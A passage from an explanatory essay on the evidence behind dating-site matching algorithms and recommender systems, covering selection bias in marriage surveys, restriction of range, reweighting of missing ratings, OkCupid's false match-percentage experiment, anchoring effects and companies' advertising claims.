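The best-known comparison of this kind appeared in 2013, when the University of Chicago psychologist John Cacioppo and his colleagues published *Marital satisfaction and break-ups differ across on-line and off-line meeting venues*. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012, more than a third of whom had met their spouse online. Two later studies addressed similar questions. Rosenfeld's *Marriage, Choice, and Couplehood in the Age of the Internet* (2017) followed American couples from 2009 to 2015, and *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love* (2025), by Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, surveyed people in 50 countries. The table gives the American marriage figures from The Journalist's Resource's summary of Cacioppo's study.

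| Study | Who took part | Outcome | Met online | Met offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioppo | Americans married 2005–2012 | Marriage had broken up | 5.96% | 7.67% |
| Cacioppo | The same | Satisfaction, out of 7 | 5.64 | 5.48 |
| Rosenfeld | American couples who met since 1995 | Break-ups per year, adjusted | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| Kowal and colleagues | Couples in 50 countries, together since 2010 or later | Satisfaction, out of 5, adjusted | 4.20 | 4.28 |

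Cacioppo's differences favour meeting online, and according to Live Science's *Online Dating*, they remained after adjustment for year of marriage, gender, age, education, income, ethnicity, employment and religion. Cacioppo told the site that they "may not simply be the result of selection biases based on demographics". He was right, but people can also differ in ways that demographics don't capture. If 94% of the online couples and 82% of the others were steady in the sense used above, 5.9% and 7.7% respectively would have broken up, almost exactly what he found.

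Another result from the same survey points towards selection. People who grew up together, or met at school or a place of worship, were more satisfied than people who met at work, in a bar or on a blind date, though no algorithm introduced any of these couples. Schools and places of worship may be better places to meet a spouse, or the people who meet one there might have been happy wherever they met.

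eHarmony commissioned the survey, and Cacioppo was its paid scientific adviser, according to UChicago News' *Meeting online leads to happier, more enduring marriages*. Another author, Gian Gonzaga, had directed eHarmony's laboratory. The Durango Herald reported that the company paid the polling firm Harris Interactive $130,000 to collect the data. Cacioppo said that he had complete control under his agreement with eHarmony, that he would have published whatever he found, and that two independent statisticians from Harvard were among the authors. This may well have protected the analysis, but it could do nothing about who had chosen to look for a spouse online.

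The statistician Giles Hooker, quoted in Knight Science Journalism (2013), made a different criticism. He said that almost any difference will be statistically significant in a sample this large, and he called these differences "really small effects".

Rosenfeld's first, unadjusted comparison is misleading in the other direction. Couples who had met online had 2.46 times the odds of breaking up. But they had been together for an average of 4.4 years at the start, against 19.1 years for the others, and couples who have lasted 19 years seldom separate. When he looked only at couples who had met since 1995 and adjusted for relationship length and other factors, the odds ratio fell to 0.96, or practically no difference.

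His study is consistent with Cacioppo's, though. It had too few break-ups to detect a small effect, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between 0.66 and 1.39. Cacioppo's raw rates give a ratio of about 0.76, which is within that range.

Kowal and colleagues found the reverse of Cacioppo's result, with slightly less satisfaction and love among people who had met online. They also cite several studies that found no significant difference in satisfaction, including a Swiss one, *The demography of swiping right*. They put their own gap at 0.43 standard deviations, but it can't be more than 0.2, because the gap is 0.08 points and whole-number answers that average about 4.2 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.4. They suggest that online dating has changed, as quick swiping on phones has replaced websites with long profiles and matching algorithms.

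The three studies disagree, and none of them tested a matching algorithm. "Online" included chat rooms, forums and social networks, and only about 45% of the online couples in Cacioppo's survey had met on a dating site. Many dating sites also let customers browse for themselves. When asking how couples met, Kowal and colleagues offered only two answers, online or "in a traditional way". None of the comparisons used a compatibility score, so they couldn't show whether couples with higher scores did better.

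Comparing eHarmony's customers with everyone else wouldn't have solved the problem either. *Online Dating* (Finkel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes three services a site may offer: access to people one wouldn't otherwise meet, a way to communicate with them, and matching by an algorithm. A woman in a small town may find a good husband on a site because it shows her 500 single men when she knew only five. Her marriage would count as a success for the site, but the algorithm might have done no better than an alphabetical list of the same men.

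### How a site ends up with steady couples

The simplest way for a dating site to select who ends up in its data is to turn people away. The Los Angeles Times' *Dating service branches out from evangelical roots* (2005) reported that eHarmony refused people who had been married more than twice because, according to its founder, Neil Clark Warren, statistics showed that their future marriages were likely to end in divorce. It also refused people whose answers suggested severe depression. Depression was one of the best predictors of dissatisfaction in the 43 studies of couples, so this rule alone would probably have raised the average happiness of the site's marriages.

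A site can produce the figures in the first example by refusing about a fifth of its applicants. If 71 of 100 applicants are steady and the site refuses 21 of the other 29, about 90% of the remaining members are steady, and random pairing will make about 80% of the couples steady. The refused applicants also look for partners elsewhere, and their break-ups there make the site's competitors look worse.

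Finkel and colleagues accept that some sites may be able to exclude people who would be poor partners for anyone, which might benefit customers. If Ruth joins a site that does this well, her chances of finding a good partner improve, just as they would if a friend introduced her only to kind men. But the site would be predicting partner effects rather than compatibility.

Price and effort can have the same result even when a site refuses no one. In 2005 eHarmony charged up to $50 a month, while its larger competitors charged up to $30, and its questionnaire had 436 questions. Someone who wants a few casual dates is unlikely to spend that much time and money. The questionnaire would therefore have attracted people who wanted to marry even if the company had never used their answers.

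Among heterosexual couples in Rosenfeld's data who had met through a dating site and stayed together, half had married within three to four years, whereas it took more than ten years for half of the couples who had met offline to marry. Only 13 marriages in the follow-up data had begun on a dating site, but a larger set of past marriages showed the same pattern. Rosenfeld says he can't rule out that the whole difference came from marriage-minded people choosing the sites.

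Breakups also change which couples end up in the data. Imagine 100 couples who meet by chance, half of them steady. Each year 1% of the steady couples and 15% of the others break up. After ten years about 45 steady couples and ten others are left, so 82% of the surviving couples are steady, a higher share than on the dating site in the first example. A survey of people who are still together will show that they are content, but it will leave out the couples who broke up.

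The 50-country result is difficult to interpret because the sample contained only current couples. Kowal and colleagues were concerned that more of the unhappy couples who met offline might already have broken up, which would make meeting offline look better than it was. They tried to correct for this by giving some couples more weight, so that the online and offline groups were similar in age, gender, social status and length of relationship, and they found the same pattern. But reweighting the remaining couples can't show how many unhappy couples had already broken up.

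#### Success stories

A company can also study only its happy customers. In *Enhancing Mate Selection through the Internet*, Carter and Buckwalter compared 1,062 eHarmony-matched couples with 1,040 married couples from a commercial survey panel. Both researchers worked for eHarmony. In the matched group, 66% of people described their marriage as "extremely happy" or "perfect", compared with 39% in the comparison group. About 60% of the matched couples had a quality score as high as the top quarter of comparison couples.

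These gaps are far larger than Cacioppo's, and the way eHarmony found its couples explains much of the difference. The couples had told the company that they were engaged or married, and it encouraged such reports with contests and holiday prizes. Around half had taken part in its earlier research. When Carter and Buckwalter invited couples to the new survey, 31% of the eHarmony couples took part, compared with 7% of the others. The eHarmony couples had been married for 2.4 years on average and the others for 14.4, and about twice as many of the eHarmony spouses had a university degree.

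Carter and Buckwalter adjusted for age, income, education, children and years married. They also compared 157 couples from each group who had been married for five years or less, and the gap hardly shrank, which is good evidence that the length of the marriages didn't cause it. But this comparison doesn't correct for the fact that one group consisted of people who had wanted to tell a company about their wedding. Carter and Buckwalter acknowledge that a wish to be seen as a "success" may have influenced who took part.

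Suppose a site's introductions lead to 1,000 marriages, of which 500 are happy. If 60% of the happy couples send in their story but only 10% of the others do, the company hears from 300 happy couples and 50 others. It will conclude that 86% of its marriages are happy, when only 50% are. To get the correct figure, it would have to follow all 1,000 couples. To judge its matching, it would also need data on the people it introduced who never married anyone.

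### When a useful score looks useless

The selection effects described so far make an ineffective algorithm look good. Selection can also hide the fact that a score works. If a dating site introduces only pairs with high scores, nearly all the couples in its records will have high scores, and those scores will vary too little to explain much of why some couples got on and others didn't. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

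Let $r$ be the correlation between the score and how well a pair gets on, across all possible pairs. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of the scores among the pairs who met, divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation among those who met is

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

If the scores follow a bell curve and the site introduces only the top tenth, $u$ is about 0.41, and a correlation of 0.3 shrinks to 0.13. The average pair the site introduces would be about half a standard deviation better than a random pair, or roughly one point on the ten-point scale used earlier. But a researcher with the site's records would find that the score picks the better of two dates 54 times in 100, instead of 60, and might reasonably call it useless.

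The researcher could rearrange the formula to recover the 0.3, since the site can calculate scores for pairs who never met. But that assumes the score alone decided who met, and customers look at photos and profiles too. Suppose Ruth can also search the site for men with low scores, and she meets one only when he looks wonderful. The low-scoring men she meets are then better than usual in other ways, so her good evenings with them lower the measured correlation. It could even be negative for a useful score.

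Companies whose scores fail an outside test can therefore say, with some justification, that the test had too narrow a range. Married couples already tend to resemble each other, which may be one reason similarity explains so little of their satisfaction. This objection doesn't apply to the Northwestern speed dates, because no algorithm had decided which students would meet. It does apply to Keeper, because its promise never to override a client's criteria narrows the range in the same way.

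The same problem may have affected the MovieLens members who forecast their own ratings. The researchers could score a forecast only if the member later watched the film, and people rarely watch films they expect to hate. With a wider range of films, the members might have beaten the algorithms by more.

### Ratings that nobody gave

Recommender systems learn from logs of what people watched, bought or rated, and people mostly rate what they chose or what the system showed them. Testing on held-out ratings doesn't correct for this selection, because those ratings come from the same logs.

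Suppose Ruth would give ten horror films 5 stars each and ten romances 1 star each. She has a 50% chance of watching and rating each horror film and a 10% chance for each romance, so on average her log will contain five horror films and one romance. Recommender A predicts 5 stars for every film. Recommender B predicts 4 stars for each horror film and 2 for each romance.

| | Average error on all 20 films | Average error on the 6 she rated |
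|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 2.0 stars | 0.67 stars |
| Recommender B | 1.0 star | 1.0 star |

Predictor B is twice as accurate as predictor A about which films a viewer likes, but A scores better on the log because the log contains only one of the ten romances that A gets wrong.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, correct for this by weighting each rating by the inverse of its chance of being in the log. If $\delta$ is the error on one film and $p$ the chance that its rating was observed, the estimated average error over $N$ films is

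$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{observed}} \frac{\delta}{p}.$$

Each horror rating counts as 1/0.5 = 2 films and the romance rating as 1/0.1 = 10. Recommender A's weighted error is (5 × 0 × 2 + 4 × 10)/20 = 2, and B's is (5 × 1 × 2 + 1 × 10)/20 = 1. Both match the true errors. The method works because a rating with a one-in-ten chance of appearing counts ten times when it does appear.

Schnabel and colleagues tested it on partly artificial MovieLens data in which they knew every rating. They revealed about 5% of the ratings in a pattern that imitated the real one, then estimated the error of several recommenders they had deliberately made inaccurate.

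| How they spoiled the recommender | True error | Estimate from the log | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted 5 stars for some 1-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Predicted 5 stars for as many 4-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |
| Predicted 3 or 4 stars for everything | 1.320 | 0.387 | 1.314 |

The unweighted estimate ranked the first two recommenders in the wrong order because hardly anyone had rated the terrible films. A company that relied on it would have chosen the recommender that mistakes terrible films for excellent ones.

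The weighted estimates were this good partly because the researchers had set the chances themselves. A company that decides which advertisements to show can also know the chances, but when people choose their own films, someone has to estimate them from the log. If Ruth watches a romance because a friend who shares her taste insists on it, and the log has no record of the friend, both the estimate and the weights will be wrong.

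Weighting also adds noise. In the example, Ruth has a 35% chance of rating none of the ten romances, in which case recommender A appears to make no errors. She has a 19% chance of rating two, and then its estimated error is 4 stars. The estimate is right on average, and across thousands of users the fluctuations mostly cancel, but a few ratings that were very unlikely to be made can still dominate the total. Schnabel and colleagues reduce the problem by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, which introduces a small bias.

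Reweighting cannot correct for pairs who had no chance of rating each other. If a site never introduces pairs who score in the bottom half, its records contain no ratings from those pairs to weight more heavily.

Even a perfect correction for missing ratings would not show whether the recommender had helped anyone. In *Human-centered recommender systems*, Konstan and Terveen recall an example that their colleague John Riedl liked to use. A sign in an American supermarket saying "buy bananas and bread" would have an excellent purchase rate, because most shoppers buy both anyway. The sign would have a good record without influencing what people bought, like the dating site whose members were steady before they joined.

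One way to improve the weights is to collect some ratings that don't depend on anyone's choice, for instance by asking people to rate films picked at random. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use a small set of such ratings to correct what a model has learned from a large log, and notes that these ratings are expensive and therefore few. They would be even harder for a dating site to collect, since a bad film takes up two hours of Ruth's evening, while a random date takes up a second person's evening as well.

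## Predictions that change what they predict

A dating site could introduce people at random and still draw the wrong conclusion about its predictions if it also showed them a match score. Suppose Ruth and Ben see that they are a 90% match, meet, and get on well. The site counts this as a correct prediction, but seeing the score may have helped them get on. In that case, the same score would also have helped two people chosen at random.

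A score can help cause the outcome it predicts in three ways. The first is expectation. Because Ruth thinks Ben suits her, she replies sooner and forgives a dull first half hour. The second is exposure. Ruth can choose only among the men the site shows her, so if they are all like Ben, she will end up with someone like Ben. The third is adaptation. Ruth's taste moves towards what the site offers, and after a year of seeing men like Ben she prefers them. Tong, Hancock and Slatcher point out that a site's recommendations can work in the first two ways at once, since they direct daters' attention to some people and away from others, and may also raise daters' hopes of the people they see.

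### OkCupid's false match percentages

OkCupid is a dating site that scores pairs of users by their answers to its questions. Malysz (2016) explains the calculation in *OKCupid*. Users answer each question, choose the answers they want from a partner, and mark how much the question matters, from 0 points for "irrelevant" to 250 for "mandatory". If Ben's answers earn 90% of the points Ruth allotted, and hers earn 40% of the points he allotted, their match is the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, or 60%. The site then allows for a margin of error, so two people who have answered only two questions in common can't score above 50%.

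Christian Rudder, one of the site's founders, wrote in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014) that the percentage predicted relationships very well by the company's internal measures. Pairs with a high percentage had more success with their messages, talked for longer and exchanged contact details more often. He added that the company worried the percentage might work only because the site told people it did.

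OkCupid took pairs whose calculated match was 30% and told them it was 90%. It then showed good matches a bad score. *Does Homogamy Matter* (Wade, 2014) reports that the full design used pairs with a calculated match of 30%, 60% or 90% and showed them one of these figures at random, so the displayed figure was wrong two-thirds of the time. OkCupid measured whether a first message led to a conversation, which it defined as an exchange of four messages. CNNMoney's *OkCupid set up bad dates in 'an experiment'* (2014) gave the conversation rates for the four combinations of 30% and 90% calculated and displayed matches.

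| | Site displayed 30% | Site displayed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated match 30% | 10% | 17% |
| Calculated match 90% | 16% | 20% |

The site normally displays the figure it has calculated, so its everyday records contain only the 10% and the 20%. From those, a good match seems to double the chance of a conversation. The other two cells let us split the 10-point difference. With the displayed figure unchanged, a better calculated match added 6 or 3 points, an average of 4.5. With the calculated match unchanged, a higher displayed figure added 7 or 4 points, an average of 5.5. So a bit more than half of the apparent accuracy came from the suggestive effect of the displayed figure.

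Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth", which fairly describes the 17% and 16% results. But he also noted that pairs did best when they were a good match and knew it.

The false score affected first messages too. Malysz reports that when the calculated match was 30%, the chance of a first message was 14.2% if the site displayed 30% and 16.9% if it displayed 90%. Multiplying these chances by the conversation rates gives the share of all such pairs that reached a conversation, which rose from about 1.4% to 2.9%. This share measures the effect better than the table does, because the table counts only pairs in which someone had already written, and the displayed score influenced who wrote.

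### What the experiment leaves out

Rudder's post doesn't give the number of pairs, as a reader of Wade's article complained. The gap between 17% and 20% is the main evidence that the calculation matters once people believe they are a good match, but it could easily be due to chance if each cell had fewer than about 1,300 first messages. OkCupid had millions of users, so the cells may well have been large enough, but nobody outside the company can check.

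OkCupid randomized the displayed match percentage but not the calculated one. A pair can reach a calculated 90% only if both people have answered a fair number of the same questions, and people who answer a lot of questions are probably keener on the site and more likely to reply to anyone. Unless OkCupid allowed for this, some of the 4.5 points that seem to come from compatibility are an actor effect, meaning they come from these users' general tendency to reply.

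The experiment also compares very good matches with very bad ones, but a customer wants to know how much better a 90% match is than an ordinary pair. If conversations become steadily more likely as the match improves, that difference must be smaller than the one between 90% and 30% matches.

The most common complaint was that exchanging four messages falls far short of a date, let alone a relationship. One woman who commented on Rudder's post had gone on dates with matches above 90% and talked for two hours with men who bored her, because she trusted the number and hoped things would improve, yet she would have counted as a success. Rudder found the same pattern in exchanges of contact details, but those data were noisier, and exchanging contact details still falls short of meeting.

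The four-message rule could also understate the algorithm's accuracy. A reader of Wade's article pointed out that many of OkCupid's questions are about things that don't come up early on, such as religion or how often someone wants sex. Two people who disagree about these may enjoy messaging for a week but be miserable by their second year together. If so, the calculated match would matter more later in a relationship, and the effect of the displayed match would presumably wear off.

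### Objections to testing on users

OkCupid published its results a month after Facebook caused an outcry by changing what nearly 700,000 people saw in their news feeds. Rudder's defence was that every website experiments on its users. A reader with experience of psychology experiments replied that this one was different in kind. Comparing two page layouts doesn't deceive anybody, he argued, whereas OkCupid had told people something it believed to be untrue, and it should have had an independent group to review such plans. When an interviewer asked Rudder about hiring an ethicist, he answered: "To wring his hands all day for a hundred thousand dollars a year?" (PressThink's *Listener's guide to Christian Rudder explaining why OkCupid experimented with unwitting users* (2014) quotes the exchange.)

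Rudder gave a better answer in a radio interview (Zwillich and Rudder, 2014, *It's Not OK Cupid*), where he argued that if the company never tested its algorithm, it might be misleading all of its users and not just a few. This is a strong point, because the only way to separate the effect of the calculated match from the effect of the displayed percentage is to show some users a percentage that differs from the calculated one. But it doesn't justify testing without consent, since OkCupid could have invited users to join a test in which some of the percentages would be wrong. Volunteers might have trusted the percentages less, which would have made the suggestion effect smaller, but OkCupid could still have compared good and bad matches.

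Todd Zwillich, the interviewer, raised the case of someone who missed a good partner because of a false low score. Rudder replied that the company had later given the correct percentage to everyone who sent a message after seeing a false one. By that account, the person Zwillich was worried about, who saw a false 30% and decided not to write, would never have found out.

### False predictions and honest ratings

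Recommender systems have the same problem when they show people a predicted rating and then ask for a real one. Psychologists call it anchoring when seeing a number pulls a person's later judgement towards it. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on this effect.

In the first study, about 200 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five. Most of them saw a message with the rating a recommender system supposedly expected them to give, either 1.5 or 4.5. The researchers had made up both numbers.

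| What viewers saw | Average rating after "1.5" | Average rating after "4.5" |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction, before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| The prediction, after the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| A prediction from a system "in its early stages" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode an average of 3.22 stars. The gap of 0.70 stars in the first row is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a single sentence shown on a screen.

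In the second row, viewers saw the prediction after the episode, so it can't have changed how much they laughed, but it moved their ratings about as much as a prediction shown beforehand. So the prediction probably changed the ratings viewers gave rather than how much they enjoyed the show. This hardly helps someone testing an algorithm, since the test uses those ratings as its outcome.

The second experiment showed people a real recommender's prediction for a programme they hadn't seen, sometimes raised or lowered by 1.5 stars. Ratings after raised and lowered predictions differed by 0.52 stars. The third experiment used jokes, and each star added to or taken off the prediction moved people's ratings by 0.35 stars on average. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), the same team tried seven ways of displaying joke predictions that they had moved one star up or down. The gap between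 ratings after raised and lowered predictions ranged from 0.45 stars for a simple binary recommendation to 0.80 for an exact number. Jesse Bockstedt, one of the researchers, told Emory Business (*Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game*, 2020) that the bias is particularly strong for a specific value such as a percentage, which is how OkCupid displays a match.

These effects are big enough to make a worthless recommender look respectable. Imagine a site that shows a random number beside each joke, with the same spread as real ratings. If every extra star in the number adds 0.35 stars to the rating, the correlation between the two is

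$$\frac{0.35}{\sqrt{1 + 0.35^2}} \approx 0.33.$$

The site would appear to pick the funnier of two jokes 61 times in 100. Testing it on held-out data wouldn't reveal the problem, because people also saw a number when they gave those ratings. This effect couldn't have helped the algorithm that beat friends at predicting jokes, since the museum visitors rated the jokes before anyone made predictions. Users would eventually stop trusting random numbers, but a recommender only has to be a little better than random for its errors to go unnoticed.

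By comparison, the gain from personalisation was tiny. On the jokes in the 2019 study, the researchers' chosen algorithm was off by 0.680 stars on average. A formula that used only how funny people found each joke overall, and how generously each person rated jokes, was off by 0.690.

*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found that removing the bias after ratings are collected is very problematic, probably because the bias differs so much between people and items. In the third of the original experiments, the correlation between the change in the prediction and the change in the rating ranged from −0.27 for one participant to 0.87 for another. It is better to collect the rating before the person sees a prediction. The blinded tests described later apply the same idea to dates.

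Anchoring has limits. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* that ranked lists of recommendations, without predicted ratings, had no discernible effect on how people rated the items. The bottom row of the sitcom table shows that people also discount a source they have reason to doubt. The remaining gap of 0.25 stars in that row could be due to chance.

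This may explain part of OkCupid's result. A reader of Wade's article wrote that she trusted the percentage because her conversations with people above 70% had always gone better, so she would give a man with a surprisingly high score a second look. By her account, a false 90% works because most 90% scores are genuine. A site that made up all its scores might lose the effect within months.

### Belief in the algorithm and first dates

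None of these experiments followed people to a real date, but Liesel Sharabi, who studies online dating at Arizona State University, did so for her dissertation, *Modality Switching in Online Dating* (2015). She surveyed people before and after their first meeting with someone from a dating site or app. In the first survey, she asked how strongly they believed that matching algorithms work.

People with more faith in algorithms were more likely to want to see their date again. The effect was 0.20 standard deviations among 93 people, and belief explained about 4% of the differences in how much people wanted this. Sharabi tested four other outcomes, including changes in attraction, and found no clear link with any, although all four effects were in the same direction. If the five outcomes were independent, there would be a 23% chance that at least one reached statistical significance by luck.

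Sharabi also compared two groups of daters, those a site had matched and those who had found each other by searching. The searchers rated another date as more likely, averaging 76 against 61, but the groups did not differ clearly on the other four measures. In a later article, *Exploring How Beliefs About Algorithms Shape (Offline) Success in Online Dating* (2021), she concluded that whether algorithms worked mattered less than whether people thought they did.

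The evidence fits an expectation effect, but also other explanations. Because people stated their beliefs first, a good date can't have caused the belief. But optimists may both trust algorithms and enjoy dates, and because the same person supplied both answers, mood or answering habits could have affected both. Someone may also believe in algorithms because one has worked well for them before. Sharabi could only observe who believed, whereas OkCupid decided at random who saw a high score. A convincing study would assign scores at random, as OkCupid did, and ask people about real dates, as Sharabi did.

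*Thinking a date likes you makes you like them more* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a speed-dating study in which people who thought a date saw them favourably felt more romantic interest in return. A 90% match score implies that the other person will probably like you, so it could raise your interest in the same way. However, thinking that a date liked them didn't make people more attractive to that date. Those who judged correctly how they came across received more interest, so a false score might raise Ruth's interest in Ben without raising his in her.

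Expectations may also have affected some earlier results. The students at the 1966 dance thought a computer had matched them, and eHarmony's married couples knew that a company with a scientific reputation had introduced them. That knowledge may have contributed to the happiness the couples reported.

### Why clicks and swipes are weak evidence

Companies can record what people do instead of asking for ratings. But a swipe depends on the display as much as a rating does, and also on which people the site showed.

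Suppose a woman on a dating site has no preference about height and says yes to half of all men. The site first shows her five tall men and five short ones, and by chance she says yes to three of the tall men and two of the short ones. The site then shows her 100 more tall men. She now has about 53 yeses for tall men and two for short ones, which looks like strong evidence of a preference she doesn't have. An analyst who compares rates will see 50% against 40%, which is closer to the truth. But the 40% is based on only five men, and it won't become more accurate because the site has stopped showing her short men.

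This feedback loop corrects some mistakes and preserves others. If the site had overrated short men, it would have shown her plenty of them and learned from her swipes. Because it underrated them, it doesn't show them to her and gets no new data. Anchoring alone is less of a problem because the error soon fades. If Ruth would rate a film 3 but sees a prediction of 4, she might give it 3.35. If the site then predicts 3.35 for a similar film, she would give that one about 3.12.

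It is harder to say whether people's tastes adapt to what they see. The sitcom viewers saw one prediction and rated one episode, and Adomavicius and colleagues list the effect of repeated biased recommendations as an open question. The best evidence against a lasting change comes from a music study, *Do Social Explanations Work?* (Sharma and Cosley, 2012). In it, 237 people saw unfamiliar artists along with a reason to try them, such as the name of a friend who liked them. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average willingness to try an artist was 2.08 with a random friend's name and 2.71 with a close friend's name and the number of friends who agreed. About five days later, 175 of them listened to some of the artists without seeing the reasons, and the kind of reason they had been shown did not affect how much they liked the music.

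The same study found that people's willingness to try an artist was only weakly related to how much they liked the songs. Sharma and Cosley compare willingness to a click and liking to a purchase, and recommend that designers model both. An algorithm trained on clicks would learn which reasons persuade people to try an artist.

Rudder's post reports a similar result. OkCupid once ran an app that sent people on blind dates, and users had about as good a time whether or not their date was good-looking. When the same women judged men on the website, looks mattered to them as much as to everyone else. On the blind dates, the women were, if anything, slightly less happy with better-looking men, which is surprising because people at the 1966 dance liked better-looking dates more. But it makes sense that looks would matter more when judging a profile than when spending an evening with someone. In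 another OkCupid test, the text of a profile accounted for less than 10% of the impression it made, so people were mostly rating the photo.

Context can change behaviour within minutes. In January 2013, OkCupid removed all photos from its site for seven hours. When the photos returned, 2,200 people were in the middle of conversations that had begun without photos, and those conversations "melted away". These people had apparently liked each other until they saw the photos, so a company that inferred preferences from message counts would have to decide whether to rely on behaviour before or after the photos returned.

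People also swipe for reasons that have little to do with the person in the photo. *Dating algorithms?*, a survey of 521 young dating app users, examines the fear of missing out on someone better as a cause of excessive swiping. If that fear is why Ruth swiped right on 40 men in an afternoon, a company that counts her swipes learns more about her state of mind than about her taste.

All this favours asking people what they value on reflection, as researchers suggested after comparing stated and engagement-based news rankings. That isn't enough by itself, because the sitcom viewers also gave considered opinions, and a made-up number still shifted those opinions. People should answer after the experience, with no score visible, and preferably late enough for any excitement about the score to have faded.

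### Is a self-fulfilling match a fault?

A made-up score can still lead someone to a good partner. People may well give up too early on those they would have come to like, as Erica Solberg might have swiped left on the man from Known. If a score gets two people through an awkward first hour and they are glad of it a year later, it has helped them in a way that a more accurate algorithm might not have.

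The company's claim to have predicted this is still false. Ruth did like Ben, but the claim to know whom she will like implies that she would have liked him more than a man shown with the same score whose answers matched hers less well. On OkCupid's measure, the difference between those two men was 3 percentage points.

A score that works only because people believe it can't help Ruth choose between Ben and Carl, since whichever of them got the 90% would seem the better match. Ben's high score may also hurt Carl, if Ruth answers Ben because of it and doesn't get round to answering Carl. OkCupid's figures don't show whether false scores increased the total number of conversations or just moved them around. False low scores also do harm, cutting the conversation rate of good matches from 20% to 16%.

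If a dating company is honest about its weak algorithm, encouraging people to give each other a proper chance anyway might not work. In the sitcom experiment, the prediction lost most of its effect once viewers learned that the system was tentative. If dating scores work the same way, a company with a weak algorithm could help its customers only while they overestimated it.

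## Secret algorithms and the evidence behind their advertising

Customers learn about a matching algorithm mostly from the company that sells it, which usually keeps the formula secret. According to Finkel and colleagues, Gian Gonzaga, then eHarmony's chief scientist, refused to let outsiders inspect its algorithm because that would "reveal the site's 'secret sauce' to competitors". So anyone checking an advertisement has to rely on what the company publishes or find a test that doesn't need the formula.

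### What the companies promised

Finkel and colleagues collected dating sites' claims for their 2012 review of online dating, and the claims varied. eHarmony said it delivered "more than just dates". Chemistry.com told customers that "only you know who is right for you" and offered an easy first step. The anthropologist Helen Fisher designed Chemistry.com's questionnaire, which sorts people into four types that she links to testosterone, oestrogen, dopamine and serotonin. One question is about the length of a person's index finger relative to the ring finger, which Fisher considers a sign of testosterone.

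ScientificMatch, which compared customers' immune genes, promised a better sex life and healthier children. Its evidence came from studies in which people preferred the smell of T-shirts worn by others whose immune genes differed from their own. But people also seem to prefer the faces of those with similar immune genes, so the same field of research could justify the opposite match.

The German service Parship advertised that a single person falls in love through it every 11 minutes. That comes to about 48,000 people a year, but it can't be turned into a success rate without knowing how many people joined. In 2018 Hinge said that its users were eight times as likely to go on a date with the person it labelled "Most Compatible" as with its other recommendations. Users could see the label, so the label itself could have caused some of the difference, just as false match percentages influenced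 OkCupid's users.

| Service | Outcome it promised | What it offered in support |
|---|---|---|
| eHarmony | A happy, lasting marriage | A patent, a study by its own staff and a survey it paid for |
| Chemistry.com | Attraction | Figures on how consistent its questionnaire is, but almost none on whether it predicts attraction |
| PerfectMatch | A "perfect match" | No research that Finkel and colleagues knew of |
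| Parship | Falling in love | In its slogan, a count without a number of members |
| Hinge | A date | A ratio from its own early test |

Tinder made a weaker claim when it explained its algorithm in 2019. The company said that the app no longer relied on a single desirability score and adjusted whom people see according to who likes or rejects them. The explanation did not cover how well the app predicts anything.

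Hinge's choice of algorithm isn't evidence that it predicts preferences well. According to *Dating Apps Matching Algorithms*, a set of university slides, Hinge uses the Gale-Shapley algorithm, which pairs people so that no two would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. To do this, it needs to know how everyone ranks their possible partners. Suppose Ruth and Nina both prefer Adam to Ben, and both men prefer Nina. The algorithm pairs Nina with Adam and Ruth with Ben. If the app wrongly predicts that Nina prefers Ben, the algorithm pairs her with Ben and Ruth with Adam, although Nina and Adam would both prefer each other. The algorithm works correctly in both cases, but the second result is wrong because the prediction was wrong.

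The newer AI matchmakers have made claims that are harder to check. Known compares itself to a well-connected friend but doesn't specify an outcome. In December 2025 Hinge's founder, Justin McLeod, left to start Overtone. Match Group described it as using AI and voice tools to help people connect more thoughtfully, a claim that no result could contradict.

#### Marriages as proof

eHarmony's most frequent evidence was the number of its customers who married. In a press release, eHarmony said that 542 people marry every day in the United States "as a result of eHarmony", nearly 5% of new marriages, and gave a 2009 survey as the source. Two people marry at each wedding, so this is the same figure as the 271 marriages a day that Shambora reported. A survey can find out where couples met, but "as a result of" also implies that they wouldn't have married otherwise.

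eHarmony's marriage count looks smaller when compared with the number of people who tried the service. John Tierney's *A Match Made in the Code* (2013) reports that eHarmony had collected answers from 44 million people and credited itself with more than half a million marriages since 2005. Those marriages would include at least a million spouses, or about one in 44 of the people who answered. This understates a paying customer's chances, since many of the others never paid for a subscription, but the advertising gave no better figure.

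weAttract, in a white paper on the early sites' claims, tried to turn such totals into odds. It estimated that someone would need dates with 346 eHarmony matches to have an even chance of marrying one of them, which is about one marriage per 500 dates. At the 1.5 matches a month that the site supplied, this would take 19 years. One in 500 might still be better than the odds for dates that people arrange themselves. Without that comparison, neither the large count nor the small chance shows whether the matching worked.

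### What eHarmony disclosed

eHarmony revealed more than most of its competitors. In 2004 it received a patent, which Associated Press' *Love, patented* says some critics and competitors dismissed as gimmicky. Buckwalter, Carter and colleagues, in *Method and system for identifying people*, describe the process in steps:

1. The company collects questionnaires with numerical answers, including some from existing couples, and asks how satisfied people are in their relationships.
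2. Factor analysis condenses the answers into a smaller number of factors, each based on several related questions.
3. Regression estimates how satisfied a person with given factor scores tends to be in relationships generally.
4. A second regression estimates a couple's satisfaction from the differences between the partners' factor scores.
5. For a new customer, the system finds candidates whose general estimates are similar to the customer's, then ranks them by the couple estimate.

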